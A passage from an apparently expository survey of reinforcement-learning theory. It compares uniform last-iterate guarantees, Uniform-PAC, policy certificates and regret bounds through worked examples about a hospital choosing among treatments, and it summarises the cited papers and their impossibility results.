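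UBEV can make mistakes very late. In the simplified calculation for the three treatments, it gives the poor treatment to about 250 of the first million patients. The best treatment's bonus is nearly negligible by then, but it keeps shrinking, so UBEV occasionally chooses the poor treatment again. The 260th patient to get the poor treatment is roughly number 46 million, and the 261st, who is the last, comes after more than half a billion. Real averages fluctuate, so the timing would differ from run to run, but the bound on N_ε would hold regardless. The uniform last-iterate guarantee of Liu and colleagues rules out such late mistakes because it limits the gap in each episode according to how late the episode comes in the run.

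## Guarantees for each single episode

A limit on the total number of mistakes offers little to the patient who is about to be treated, because this treatment could be one of those mistakes. Some theorists have therefore developed two kinds of guarantee for each separate episode. A uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee sets a limit on each episode's gap in advance. A policy certificate is a limit on the gap that the learner calculates from its data and announces before the episode starts.

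### A limit that shrinks over time

Liu and colleagues call an algorithm ULI for a given δ if

with probability at least 1 − δ, Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every episode t,

where F is a polynomial in log(1/δ) multiplied by powers of log t and 1/t. In the simplest case, F is C/√t for some constant C. The guarantee is useful only if the power of 1/t is above zero. The formal definition also allows a power of zero, which every learner achieves, since no gap exceeds H.

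The guarantee concerns the last iterate rather than the best policy so far, which Ju and Lan note is hard to identify when learning from data. "Uniform" means that the limit covers every episode. A limit for one episode T chosen in advance would be much easier to obtain. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes the trivial way, which is to run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average of its choices in round T. Such a limit does not restrict earlier episodes, so a hospital could meet it by experimenting on 999,999 patients and treating only the millionth well.

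A ULI guarantee implies the guarantees of the previous sections. Suppose that, ignoring logarithms, Δ_t ≤ C/t^κ in every episode for some κ between 0 and 1.

*Mistakes.* A gap above ε is possible only while C/t^κ is above ε, which means before episode (C/ε)^(1/κ). Hence

N_ε ≤ (C/ε)^(1/κ)

for every ε at once, so the algorithm is Uniform-PAC. With κ = 1/2 the bound is C²/ε². Uniform-PAC limits only the number of ε-mistakes, whereas here there is also a date after which none can occur.

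*Regret.* Adding up C/t^κ over T episodes gives

R(T) ≤ C T^(1−κ)/(1 − κ)

or 2C√T with κ = 1/2. If the smallest non-zero gap in the problem is g, the last mistake comes before episode (C/g)², and the regret never exceeds 2C²/g.

The regret bound also limits how fast F can shrink. If F shrank like 1/t^p with p above 1/2, the regret would grow more slowly than √T on every bandit problem, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues therefore call a ULI guarantee near-optimal if F shrinks like 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

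### Why elimination works

Algorithms that permanently discard bad actions achieve this rate. Consider successive elimination with two treatments, which cure 60% and 40% of patients, and δ = 0.05. The learner gives the treatments in turn. After s patients on each, it computes

w(s) = √(ln(8s²/δ)/(2s))

and discards a treatment if its average is more than 2w(s) below the other's. The probability that an average is off by more than w(s) shrinks like 1/s², and these probabilities add up to less than δ. In at least 95% of runs, both averages therefore stay within w(s) of the true cure rates for ever. Two things follow in such a run.

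- The learner never discards the better treatment, because errors of at most w(s) on each side can put it at most 2w(s) behind.
- A treatment with gap Δ survives only while Δ ≤ 4w(s), because the observed difference is at least Δ − 2w(s).

After t patients, each treatment has had t/2 of them, so

Δ_t ≤ 4√(ln(2t²/δ)/t)

The learner does not need to know the true gap. The limit is 0.53 after 1,000 patients, 0.19 after 10,000 and 0.022 after a million. This limit rules out the poor treatment after about 8,700 patients. If the observed averages equal the true cure rates, the learner discards the poor treatment much sooner, after 939 patients on each treatment.

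Liu and colleagues gave a stronger analysis of successive elimination, already a standard algorithm. They also extended the idea to problems with infinitely many actions, each described by d numbers, where the average reward is linear in those numbers. The learner cannot test every action, so in each phase it picks at most d representatives. Every surviving action is a linear combination of these with bounded coefficients, so testing the representatives gives accurate estimates for all of them. The resulting bound shrinks like √(d³/t).

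In the remaining 5% of runs, early bad luck can make elimination discard the better treatment, and every later patient then has a gap of 0.20. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that PAC, Uniform-PAC and ULI guarantees all permit such a failure with a fixed probability. They propose limiting the expected number of ε-mistakes over all time. If that number is finite for every ε, the gap tends to zero with probability 1.

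They prove that no learner that chooses treatments without randomness can achieve this on every problem. Randomised learners can, because Sukenik and Merlis measure the average gap over the learner's random choice, not the gap of the treatment the patient receives. A learner that gives the poor treatment with probability 1% then has a gap of only 0.002. This measure is reasonable for judging the learner's rule, but it is less relevant to the 1% of patients who receive the poor treatment.

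### Why optimism falls short

UCB1 cannot have a useful ULI guarantee, because the ln t in its bonus makes it keep choosing the poor treatment. Any limit that shrinks to zero eventually drops below 0.20, the loss from choosing that treatment, so UCB1 exceeds the limit the next time it chooses it.

The lil'UCB algorithm, named after the law of the iterated logarithm, avoids the endless returns with a bonus that, like UBEV's, depends only on an action's own count. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the bonus after n tries is

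U(n) = √((ln ln n + ln(6/δ))/n)

It does stop giving the poor treatment eventually, but possibly very late. To see why, suppose that both treatments always yield exactly their average reward, so that the learner's estimates contain no noise. It picks the poor treatment when

U(n) − 0.20 ≥ U(N)

where n and N are the numbers of tries of the poor and the good treatment. With δ = 0.05, U(160) is 0.20019, which exceeds the gap by only 0.00019. The learner therefore gives the poor treatment for the 161st time only when the good treatment's bonus has fallen to 0.00019, at around patient 226 million. The 160th time comes at around patient 12 million.

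Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a small gap g, the bonus exceeds the gap at the last mistake by at most order g², ignoring logarithms. The good action's bonus is roughly 1/√N, so N must be at least of order 1/g⁴ by then. The gap at the last mistake is therefore at least of order t^(−1/4), which is much larger than t^(−1/2). In the example, the last mistake comes far later than the minimum of order 1/g⁴. Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB satisfies a ULI guarantee with a smaller power of 1/t.

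The theorem has to cover a whole class of problems, because any one late mistake fits a bound of C/√t if C is large enough. A gap of 0.20 at patient 226 million fits if C is about 3,000. But for a gap of g, C must be at least g√t at the time of the last mistake, and for lil'UCB this is at least of order 1/g. This minimum grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so no single C works for every problem.

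Optimism can still be the better choice for a hospital. Liu and colleagues observe that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, while elimination has lower regret later. In the example with two treatments, elimination gives the poor treatment to 939 of the first 1,878 patients, however poor its results, and then never again. By the simplified calculation used earlier, UCB1 gives it to at most about 380 of those patients, and reaches 939 only after treating about 140 million. Liu and colleagues suggest that finding the point where elimination becomes better would help users choose between the two approaches.

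### The size of the constant

A ULI guarantee is weak if its constant is large. Learner 4, which makes its last error at patient 900,000, satisfies the limit C/√t with C = 190. That limit would also allow a learner to give the poor treatment to all of the first 900,000 patients.

The constants in the proofs are smaller than this but still substantial. For K actions, Liu and colleagues prove that successive elimination satisfies

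Δ_t ≤ √(14K ln(4Kt²/δ)/t)

For the usual three treatments, with gaps of 0, 0.02 and 0.20, this limit is 0.037 after a million patients. It rules out the poor treatment after about 27,000 patients and the second-best after about 3.75 million.

Many papers state only the rate. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, complain that a rate does not show whether the multiplier is 3, 30 or 300. They study regret in tasks that never reset, where the published upper bound for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 has a constant of 34 and the classic lower bound has a constant of 0.015. They raise the latter to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the size of the problem. The ratio of the upper and lower constants is meaningless, because the two bounds contain different powers of the number of states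 and different logarithms. They recommend that authors report every constant with these other terms, the run length from which it applies and any knowledge the learner needs in advance.

A better rate may come with a much worse constant. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, study a randomised algorithm called 1/2-Tsallis-INF, which also performs well when rewards change unpredictably. It keeps a running estimate of each action's total loss and picks an action with a probability that falls roughly with the square of its estimated extra loss. They prove that its expected gap shrinks like 1/t. This does not contradict the 1/√t limit, because their constant depends on the problem. It is proportional to

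K⁵ ln⁴(2K)/g⁸

where g is the smallest non-zero gap. For the three treatments, this is about 10¹⁷. Even if the remaining, unspecified factor were 1, the bound would drop below 0.20 only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ patients. The algorithm itself probably does much better. If its estimates were exact, and with a typical setting of 0.5 for its learning rate, it would give the poor treatment to only about one patient in 2,600 around patient 1,000,000.

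### Eliminating whole policies

In a task with several steps, the learner has to eliminate policies, not just single actions. The tabular algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts with all deterministic policies. In each phase, it first ignores the real rewards and follows the surviving policy that leads to the least familiar states and actions. Once it knows the transition probabilities well enough, it estimates the value of every surviving policy and discards those that are clearly worse than the best.

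The learner does not need to try each policy, because the same transition data serve to evaluate all of them. The number of policies, A^(SH), enters the bound only through its logarithm, SH ln A, which is about 35 for 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps. The resulting limit on the gap is of order

√(S³AH⁵/t)

up to logarithms. In the example this is 2,500/√t, which falls below the largest possible gap of 5 only after 250,000 episodes. The implied regret is about SH = 50 times the minimax rate.

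The algorithm needs too much computing time to be practical. The example has 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵, and the algorithm as written goes through the surviving ones before every episode. A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would need 13 days for the full list. Optimistic algorithms avoid this by choosing the best action separately for each state and step. That doesn't work when the learner must choose among surviving policies, because combining actions from two of them may produce a policy it has already discarded.

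Liu and colleagues suggest that eliminating individual actions in each state might lead to an efficient algorithm. They also suspect that there is a fundamental obstacle to combining a ULI guarantee with a bound that grows only logarithmically with H.

### Announcing the gap before the episode

A ULI limit depends only on the episode number, not on anything the learner has seen, so it is the same for every patient who arrives at time t. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead requires the learner to announce, before each episode, a range that contains the expected reward of the policy it is about to run and an upper limit ε_k on that policy's optimality gap.

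Optimistic algorithms already compute half of what this takes, namely an upper bound on the best achievable value. ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") also computes a lower bound on the value of the chosen policy, with the same data and the same backward planning:

upper value = average reward + average next upper value + bonus

lower value = average reward + average next lower value − bonus

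The best policy is worth at most the upper value at the start of the episode, and the chosen policy is worth at least the lower value. The gap between the two policies is therefore at most the upper value minus the lower value, which is the certificate ε_k.

Suppose that the learner in the treatment problem has the records below. The ranges use UBEV's φ with δ = 0.05.

| Treatment | Patients so far | Cured | Range for the cure rate |
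|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4,000 | 60% | 0.547 to 0.653 |
| Second-best | 3,000 | 58% | 0.519 to 0.641 |
| Poor | 250 | 40% | 0.196 to 0.604 |

The learner picks the treatment whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, which here is the best treatment. It reports a cure rate between 0.547 and 0.653 and a gap of at most 0.106. The true gap is 0, so this bound is loose. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 18,500 patients on this treatment.

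A clinician could compare the lower end of the range with the standard of care. If the standard of care cures 50% of patients, the announced policy is good enough to use. Suppose instead that only 100 patients have had the poor treatment. Its range is then 0.083 to 0.717, so the learner picks it and announces a gap of up to 0.634. The clinician can refuse the poor treatment and give this patient the standard one.

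However, refusing deprives the learner of data, so the range for the poor treatment stays as wide as before and the learner proposes it again for the next patient. The theorem about how fast certificates shrink assumes that the learner runs the policies it announces. A clinician who refused every large certificate would stop the learner from exploring, so some patients have to accept one, or the clinician has to rule out the treatment on other grounds.

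Refusal has a much smaller downside late in a run. When lil'UCB returns to the poor treatment at patient 226 million, a certificate built from its bonus would rise from almost zero to about 0.40. The hospital could refuse every time, which would amount to eliminating the treatment by hand.

### What the learner guarantees about its certificates

Dann and colleagues define an "individual policy certificates" (IPOC) bound, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is valid in every episode and the certificates shrink. Without the second requirement, an algorithm could announce the largest possible gap before every episode, which would be correct but useless. The stronger version bounds the number of certificates above ε for every ε at once, while the weaker version bounds only the sum of the first T certificates.

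Since the certificate is never smaller than the gap, the stronger version implies Uniform-PAC, and both versions imply a regret bound. Uniform-PAC does not show which policies are good, so a hospital that runs UBEV never finds out. With certificates, the hospital can stop at any time and keep the policy with the smallest certificate. If the limit allows N certificates above ε, the hospital is sure to have one of at most ε after N + 1 episodes.

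For tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, ORLC issues at most about

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

certificates above ε, up to logarithms. This made it the first algorithm with minimax rates for both PAC and regret in tabular tasks, apart from terms that matter less for small ε and long runs. The certificates themselves helped to achieve this. As with UCB-VI, the bonus has to allow for the unknown difference between the next state's optimistic value and its true optimal value. Azar and colleagues needed an intricate argument to bound this difference, whereas ORLC simply uses the difference between its upper and lower values, which is always at least as large.

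Certificates also depend on constants. In the simpler of the two versions of ORLC, the bonus includes the term 45SH²φ². For 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.05, the total reward is at most 5, yet this term stays above 1 until the learner has tried a given action in a given state about 93,000 times. Unlike a bound such as C/√t, a certificate gives users an actual number, so they can see how loose it is.

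### Unusual patients

Certificates are most useful when patients differ. The learner may treat common kinds of patients well but have little experience with a rare kind, so a certificate can be small for one patient and large for the next. A bound that depends only on the episode number cannot reflect this difference. Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm for tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on background information about each patient.

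They tested this in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and 10 numbers describing each episode's context. Halfway through a run of 4 million episodes, they changed the mix of contexts, and the true gap and the certificates both jumped. Their correlation over the run was 0.94, although the learner had no access to the true gap. This was a single simulated task that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so it is not evidence that certificates would detect every kind of change.

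This algorithm has only the weaker kind of guarantee, which bounds the sum of the certificates. Large certificates can therefore recur forever, as long as they become rare enough. The certificates also concern only the expected reward, so a patient whose policy has a certified gap of zero may still have a bad outcome. Dann and colleagues suggest certifying the risk of very poor outcomes as a next step.

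### Certificates for finished policies

Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the tolerance, and otherwise collecting more data. More recent work applies this idea to neural network policies, but certifies them only after training.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier. ORLC has to evaluate a policy with the same data it used to choose that policy, which tends to make the policy look better than it is. For a fixed policy, a user can average the results of fresh episodes, as Li and Cheung's algorithm does when it checks a candidate. If the total reward per episode is between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true value is at most 0.027 below the average of 2,000 episodes.

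*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes a more elaborate method for deep actor-critic algorithms, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The user trains the policy, runs it for several more episodes and splits the new data into T parts. Each part tightens the bound from the earlier parts. Each of the T steps may fail with probability δ/T, so the final bound fails with probability at most δ. The method gave tight bounds with relatively few evaluation episodes.

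*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often such certificates are correct. In one set of simulated tasks, the learners' policies ran for 2,000 episodes with verified outcomes, and the method computed a lower bound on each policy's value. The bound was correct in 551 of 560 runs. Some runs shared the same policy and data, and counting these only once gives 399 correct bounds out of 404. In another set of tasks, the experimenters checked the bound after each of 2,000 steps, and it held throughout in 218 of 220 runs.

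These certificates help decide whether a policy is good enough, such as whether it beats the standard of care. They do not bound the optimality gap, because running a policy gives no information about how much better an untried one might be. ORLC can bound the gap because it explores all the alternatives, which is practical only when the learner can gather data about each of them.

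## Can one guarantee be converted into another?

Most published theorems about reinforcement learning give either a regret bound or a PAC bound, so a hospital that wants to limit the number of badly treated patients may find that the best available algorithm has only a regret bound. Whether that bound helps depends on which form of PAC guarantee the hospital needs and whether it is willing to change the algorithm.

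| Known guarantee | Desired guarantee | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake-count PAC at one ε | Regret bound for one chosen T | Yes, of order T^(2/3) |
| Mistake-count PAC at one ε | Sublinear regret for every T | No (Learner 1) |
| Regret bound that grows with T | Mistake-count PAC | No (Learner 2) |
| Regret bound | Output PAC | Yes, by drawing one of the policies used at random |
| Output PAC | Mistake-count PAC | Yes, if the learner then uses its output for ever |
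| Mistake-count PAC | Output PAC | Yes, by drawing one of the policies used at random |
| Uniform-PAC | PAC for every ε, and regret for every T | Yes |
| Uniform-PAC | Shrinking limit on each episode's gap | No (Learner 4) |
| Convergence | PAC bound | No (a gap of 1/log k) |

### From a PAC bound to a regret bound

Suppose that an algorithm makes at most C/ε² mistakes at tolerance ε. Each mistake loses at most H, and every other episode loses at most ε. With high probability, the regret after T episodes is therefore at most

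HC/ε² + εT

A small ε makes the first term large, and a large ε makes the second term large. The best choice is ε = (2HC/T)^(1/3), for which the sum is about

1.9 × (HC)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For H = 1, C = 100 and a million patients, the bound is smallest at an ε of about 0.058, where it is 88,000 lost cures. A Uniform-PAC bound with the same C gives 20,000. For a billion patients, the bounds are 8.8 million and 630,000, so the difference widens as the number of patients T grows.

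Some algorithms do lose this much, so a better proof would not help. Dann and colleagues describe a learner that follows the worst possible policy for the first C/ε² episodes and has a gap of ε in every later episode. It satisfies the PAC bound, but its regret is of order T^(2/3) or more for every T.

The conversion also works for only one T. If ε stays fixed while T grows, the term εT eventually dominates the regret, as with Learner 1, which loses 0.02 of a cure on every patient forever. The hospital could keep the regret near T^(2/3) for every T by restarting the algorithm in ever longer stages, with a smaller ε and a smaller failure probability each time. But an algorithm such as R-MAX would give the poor treatment to a new group of patients after each restart, so the total number of mistakes would be infinite.

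### From a regret bound to a PAC bound

Each ε-mistake adds more than ε to the regret R(T), so the first T episodes contain at most R(T)/ε mistakes. For the UCB algorithm, which loses about 990 cures over a million patients, this gives at most 19,800 mistakes at ε = 0.05, but the algorithm actually makes about 655. The bound on mistakes also grows with T whenever the regret bound does.

Dann and colleagues show that nothing better is possible in general. Their learner follows the best policy except when the regret bound has grown enough to allow another mistake. Suppose the bound is ln T and each mistake loses 0.20 of a cure. The learner can then make 69 mistakes in the first million episodes and 103 in the first billion, and it never has to stop making them. The same construction works for any regret bound that tends to infinity, however slowly. Only a bound that never exceeds some fixed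 number would limit the total number of mistakes.

A regret bound is much more useful if the hospital wants a single good policy. It can run the learner for T episodes and then draw one of the T policies at random. The expected gap of the drawn policy is the expected regret divided by T. Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, then gives

probability that the gap exceeds ε ≤ (expected R(T)) / (εT)

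After a million patients, UCB's average gap is about 0.00099, so the drawn treatment has a gap above 0.01 with probability at most 9.9%. The true probability is 4.4%, the share of patients who received one of the two inferior treatments.

This method needs many episodes when δ is small. To keep the failure probability below δ, the average gap has to fall below εδ instead of ε. If the regret grows like √(CT), this takes C/(ε²δ²) episodes, whereas the number of episodes a dedicated PAC algorithm needs grows only like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.05, 1/δ² is 400 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. For a task with 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, the conversion then needs about 6 million episodes and a good PAC algorithm about 45,000, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

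The O-tilde notation can hide the factor 1/δ². Chen and colleagues use the conversion to show that an algorithm with minimax regret also finds an ε-optimal policy in about SAH³/ε² episodes, "with probability approaching 1". They set δ to 1/log(SAH), so that 1/δ² counts as a logarithmic factor. For the task with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, that δ is 0.2, so the policy may be worse than promised in up to one run out of five.

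A user can avoid most of the extra samples needed for a small failure probability δ by drawing several policies and testing them. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the fact that a single draw has a gap of more than three times the average with probability at most 1/3. Its method draws about 3 ln(1/δ) policies, or 9 for δ = 0.05, estimates the value of each, and keeps the best. The chance that all nine have gaps that large is below 1 in 19,000, so most of δ is left to cover errors in the estimates.

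Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, mention another option. The hospital could keep all T policies and draw one of them at random for each future patient. The average gap of this mixture falls below ε after a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. But the usual definition of PAC requires a single policy, and it is not one. In the treatment example, the mixture would keep giving about 4% of patients the second-best treatment, even if the hospital had long known which treatment was best.

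### Two meanings of PAC

A regret bound gives no PAC bound on the number of mistakes, but it does yield a policy that meets the output form of PAC. Learner 2 has no finite mistake count, yet it gave the poor treatment to only 20 of its first million patients. A treatment drawn at random from those million choices is therefore almost certain to be the best one, as the output form requires.

For a fixed ε, each form of PAC guarantee can be converted into the other if the user may change the algorithm. A learner that outputs an ε-optimal policy after N episodes can keep using that policy, and it then makes at most N mistakes with probability 1 − δ. Conversely, if a learner makes at most F mistakes, the user can pick one of its first F/δ policies uniformly at random. The probability that this policy is not ε-optimal is at most δ plus the probability that the bound F fails.

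Combining these steps turns any low-regret algorithm into one with a finite mistake count. The hospital runs UCB for a million patients, randomly draws one of the treatments used, and gives it to everyone from then on. Unless it draws an inferior treatment, at most a million patients can receive one. But the new procedure no longer has low regret, because with a probability of about 4% it draws the second-best treatment and loses 20,000 cures on every further million patients.

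This affects Steier's survey, where he describes a "bidirectional link" between the two kinds of guarantee. He says that Uniform-PAC results yield regret bounds and that tight enough regret analyses convert back into PAC guarantees. The conversion back works for the output form, which is how he defines PAC, but not for Uniform-PAC, which he defines by counting mistakes. Even a tight regret bound does not guarantee Uniform-PAC, as Learner 2 shows by losing only four cures over a million patients. A reader who thought the link worked in both directions could wrongly conclude that UCB1 eventually stops giving the poor treatment.

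### Why no learner can have both

A missing implication still leaves room for an algorithm that has both guarantees. One NIPS reviewer at first read the results of Dann and colleagues as excluding such algorithms, then realised that they only say what follows from knowing one of the bounds. But Dann and colleagues also prove that one combination is impossible. No algorithm can have both of the following on every problem with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1:

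- a finite mistake-count PAC bound for small ε
- expected regret that is sublinear for all T

The proof compares two problems that are hard to tell apart. Treatment A cures 55% of patients in both. Treatment B cures 50% in the first and 60% in the second, so it is 0.05 worse than A in one and 0.05 better in the other.

Suppose a learner has a PAC bound that allows 20 mistakes, with δ = 0.05 and a tolerance just below 0.05. In the first problem, every patient who receives B counts as a mistake, so with probability at least 0.95 the learner gives B to at most 20 patients, however long it runs.

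Now take any such run and ask how likely the same sequence of treatments and outcomes would be in the twin problem. The learner sees the same history, so it makes each choice with the same probability. Treatment A's results are also equally likely in both problems. Only B's results differ:

- A cure is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely in the twin.
- A failure is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely.

With at most 20 patients on B, the whole sequence is at least 0.8²⁰ = 0.0115 times as likely in the twin. Adding up all the runs in which B gets at most 20 patients, the probability of such a run in the twin is at least

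0.95 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.011

In these runs, the learner gives A to all but at most 20 patients, although B is better. Each patient given A is 0.05 less likely to be cured, so the learner's expected loss in the twin is at least 0.011 × 0.05 = 0.00055 cures per patient, or about 550 per million patients. Expected regret therefore grows linearly with the number of patients.

The argument works for any finite limit F in place of 20, because 0.8^F is always above zero. To keep its expected regret in the twin sublinear, the learner must therefore give B to infinitely many patients in the first problem, which violates any finite PAC bound at that tolerance. The published proof contains some algebraic slips, but they do not affect the conclusion.

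These figures understate the risk, because 0.8²⁰ assumes that the treatment failed for all 20 patients. If it cured 10 of them, the sequence is 0.66 times as likely in the twin, so the learner could hardly tell the two problems apart. A more realistic learner might give each treatment to 500 patients and use the one with more cures from then on. It would choose wrongly in the twin about 5.5% of the time, which would lose 2,700 cures per million patients on average.

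### Fixing the number of patients in advance

If each treatment went to 5,000 patients instead, the trial would lose 250 cures, and the hospital would make the wrong choice only about twice in ten million runs. The expected regret would still grow linearly, but by one cure per 95 million patients.

The conflict is therefore much milder when the hospital knows T. It can set its failure probability at about 1/T, so that the expected loss from a wrong final choice is at most about one cure. Elimination achieves this with a number of trials that grows only with ln T. The learner has low expected regret over the T patients and, with probability 1 − 1/T, makes few mistakes. The limit on mistakes depends on T, whereas a PAC bound has to hold for an unlimited number of patients.

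The best regret bounds also rely on knowing T. *Closing the Log Gap* gives the first algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(SAH³T) with no logarithmic factor, once T is large enough. Standard bonuses contain the logarithm of T/δ on every visit, which makes the estimates almost certain to stay above the true values but adds to the regret. In the new algorithm, the logarithm shrinks as an action's visit count grows relative to about HT/(SA). Its estimates can therefore fall below the true values, and most of the proof is about limiting how much regret this adds.

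### Learners that choose at random

The proof of the impossibility theorem assumes that giving treatment B always counts as a mistake. Sukenik and Merlis point out that this fails for learners that choose at random, because the gap is averaged over the random choice. A learner that gives each patient B with probability 1% gives it to infinitely many patients without making an ε-mistake at any tolerance above 0.0005.

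Sukenik and Merlis show that this exception covers Thompson sampling, a well-known algorithm. For each treatment, the learner draws a plausible cure rate from a normal distribution centred on the treatment's average so far, with variance 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of patients who have received it. It then gives the treatment with the highest draw. For K treatments, they prove that the expected number of ε-mistakes over all time is at most of order K³/ε², for every ε at once. Markov's inequality turns this into a PAC bound, in which the number of ε-mistakes is at most the bound on the expected number divided by δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

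A bound on the expected number of mistakes also bounds the expected regret, by the same argument as for Uniform-PAC. If the expected number of mistakes is at most C/ε², the expected regret is at most 2√(CT) for every T. If it is at most C/ε, the expected regret grows at most like C ln T. Thompson sampling therefore has a finite PAC bound for every ε, sublinear expected regret and a gap that tends to zero with probability 1.

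The theorem of Dann and colleagues still holds for the treatments patients actually receive. Its likelihood argument also applies to randomised learners, because their choice probabilities are the same in both problems and cancel out. Thompson sampling gives the poor treatment to infinitely many patients, although ever more rarely, and avoids the theorem only if one counts policies instead of patients.

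A randomised learner that does not know ε also has to make more mistakes than one that does. By the Lai–Robbins theorem, a learner with low regret on every problem must give the poor treatment to about 12 ln t of the first t patients and the second-best to about 1,200 ln t. If it spreads these trials smoothly, it gives patient t the poor treatment with probability 12/t and the second-best with probability 1,200/t. The gap of its policy is then about

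(12 × 0.20 + 1,200 × 0.02)/t ≈ 27/t

This stays above 0.001 for the first 27,000 patients and above 0.000001 for the first 27 million. Sukenik and Merlis prove a lower bound of the same form, about 21/ε for these treatments when ε is small.

A learner that knows ε can do better. One such learner first eliminates bad treatments, then mostly gives the one with the best record, but with probability ε/4 it picks a treatment at random. The limit on its expected mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε once ε is below the smallest gap, so reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 less than doubles it. But the random choices never stop, and with ε = 0.05 they lose about 920 cures per million patients, so this learner has linear regret.

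### Low regret and fast identification

In the worst case, a low-regret algorithm also finds a good policy about as fast as possible. *Closing the Log Gap* obtains its PAC result as a corollary of its work on regret. On particular problems, however, achieving low regret can conflict severely with finding a good policy quickly.

Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task, adapted here to medicine. A complication develops in 1% of patients given drug A and in all patients given drug B. Two treatments exist for the complication, and their cure rates differ by 0.10. By the 1/Δ² rule, comparing them takes about 100 patients with the complication. A learner with low regret gives nearly everyone drug A, so it needs about 10,000 patients to see 100 complications. A learner that only has to find the best policy can give everyone drug B, so it needs only about 100 patients.

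No hospital would do this, but it would be sensible in a simulator. In general, if the better action leads to the second state with probability p, the low-regret learner needs about 1/(pΔ²) episodes and the other learner about 1/Δ², so the ratio between them is about 1/p, which can be arbitrarily large.

The size of the ratio matters less if the user can accept a small error. In the medical example, choosing the wrong treatment for the complication lowers the average cure rate by only 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, so there is no need to compare the treatments for it when ε is above 0.001. The same is true of the second example in Wagenmaker and colleagues, where a low-regret learner needs a number of episodes proportional to S/ε, while finding the exact best policy takes a number polynomial in S. The difference is exponential in S only if ε is exponentially small in S.

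Their algorithm, MOCA, explores on purpose. It works backwards from the last step, treating each state as a separate bandit problem and eliminating bad actions. To reach a state it needs to study, it replaces the real rewards with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else, then runs a low-regret algorithm. Low-regret algorithms are therefore useful for exploration when the reward is for reaching states that need study. MOCA also spends less effort on states that are hard to reach, because mistakes there have little effect on a policy's value. In the worst case, it needs about H² times the minimum number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

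In bandit problems, where the learner does not have to move between states to get information, the conflict is milder. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) considers a learner that has to name the best action with failure probability δ while losing as little reward as possible before it stops. When δ is small, the minimum loss is proportional to log(1/δ), with the same constant that Lai and Robbins found for regret. For the three treatments and δ = 0.05, this gives about 56 lost cures. The fastest trial, which splits about 10,000 patients almost evenly between the two good treatments, loses about 105. The trial that loses fewer cures gives nearly everybody the best treatment, so it takes far longer.

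### Knowing when to stop

The conversion by random draw requires a regret bound that the learner can compute, because the learner has to know when the average gap has fallen below εδ. A worst-case bound works, since it depends only on S, A, H and T. Many modern regret bounds are instance-dependent, and the learner cannot compute them because they contain the differences in value between actions, which it does not know.

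Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a real obstacle by building a task with many optimal actions, where a learner soon acts well but needs much longer to be sure of it. For 10,000 states, 10,000 actions, 15 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formulas give at most 3.8 million episodes before the average gap is small enough, but at least a billion episodes on average for any algorithm that must reliably output a good policy. Papers that convert an instance-dependent regret bound into a PAC episode count may therefore state a count that no PAC algorithm can achieve.

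An optimistic algorithm can still find a policy efficiently if it has its own stopping rule. Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse one that computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value and stops when they differ by at most ε. When every action has a predictable result, it is within a factor of about H³ of the best possible. When transitions are random, its bound depends on the smallest probability with which any policy reaches a state, which is the weakness in the two-drug example. For some tasks, its bound is still better than MOCA's.

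### What remains disputed

The NIPS reviewers of the Uniform-PAC paper disagreed about how much these relationships matter. One recommended deleting the entire section comparing the guarantees, and saw the algorithm as a standard regret minimiser with better confidence intervals. Another considered the new criterion the paper's main contribution. A third questioned whether the paper was the first to connect PAC with regret, since Strehl and Littman had related PAC to average loss in 2008. Dann and colleagues reply in the published version that this earlier conversion carries an extra penalty because it concerns discounted tasks that never reset.

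The disagreement about randomised learners is more substantial, because it concerns what counts as a mistake. The impossibility theorem applies in full if the hospital counts the patients who receive the poor treatment, but not if it judges only its rule for choosing treatments. It is also unclear how far the positive result extends, because Sukenik and Merlis prove it only for bandits and leave tabular tasks with several steps to future work. For K treatments, their worst-case bound for Thompson sampling is K² times their lower bound, a factor of 9 for three treatments and 10,000 for a hundred.

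The fastest way to identify a good policy on a particular task is also unsettled. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that the best algorithm will combine exploration that covers the whole task, as in MOCA, with a rule for eliminating bad actions. Kone and Jamieson's more recent algorithm matches the lower bound only as δ tends to zero, so the question is still open for a hospital that would accept δ = 0.05.

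## Regret on average and regret with high probability

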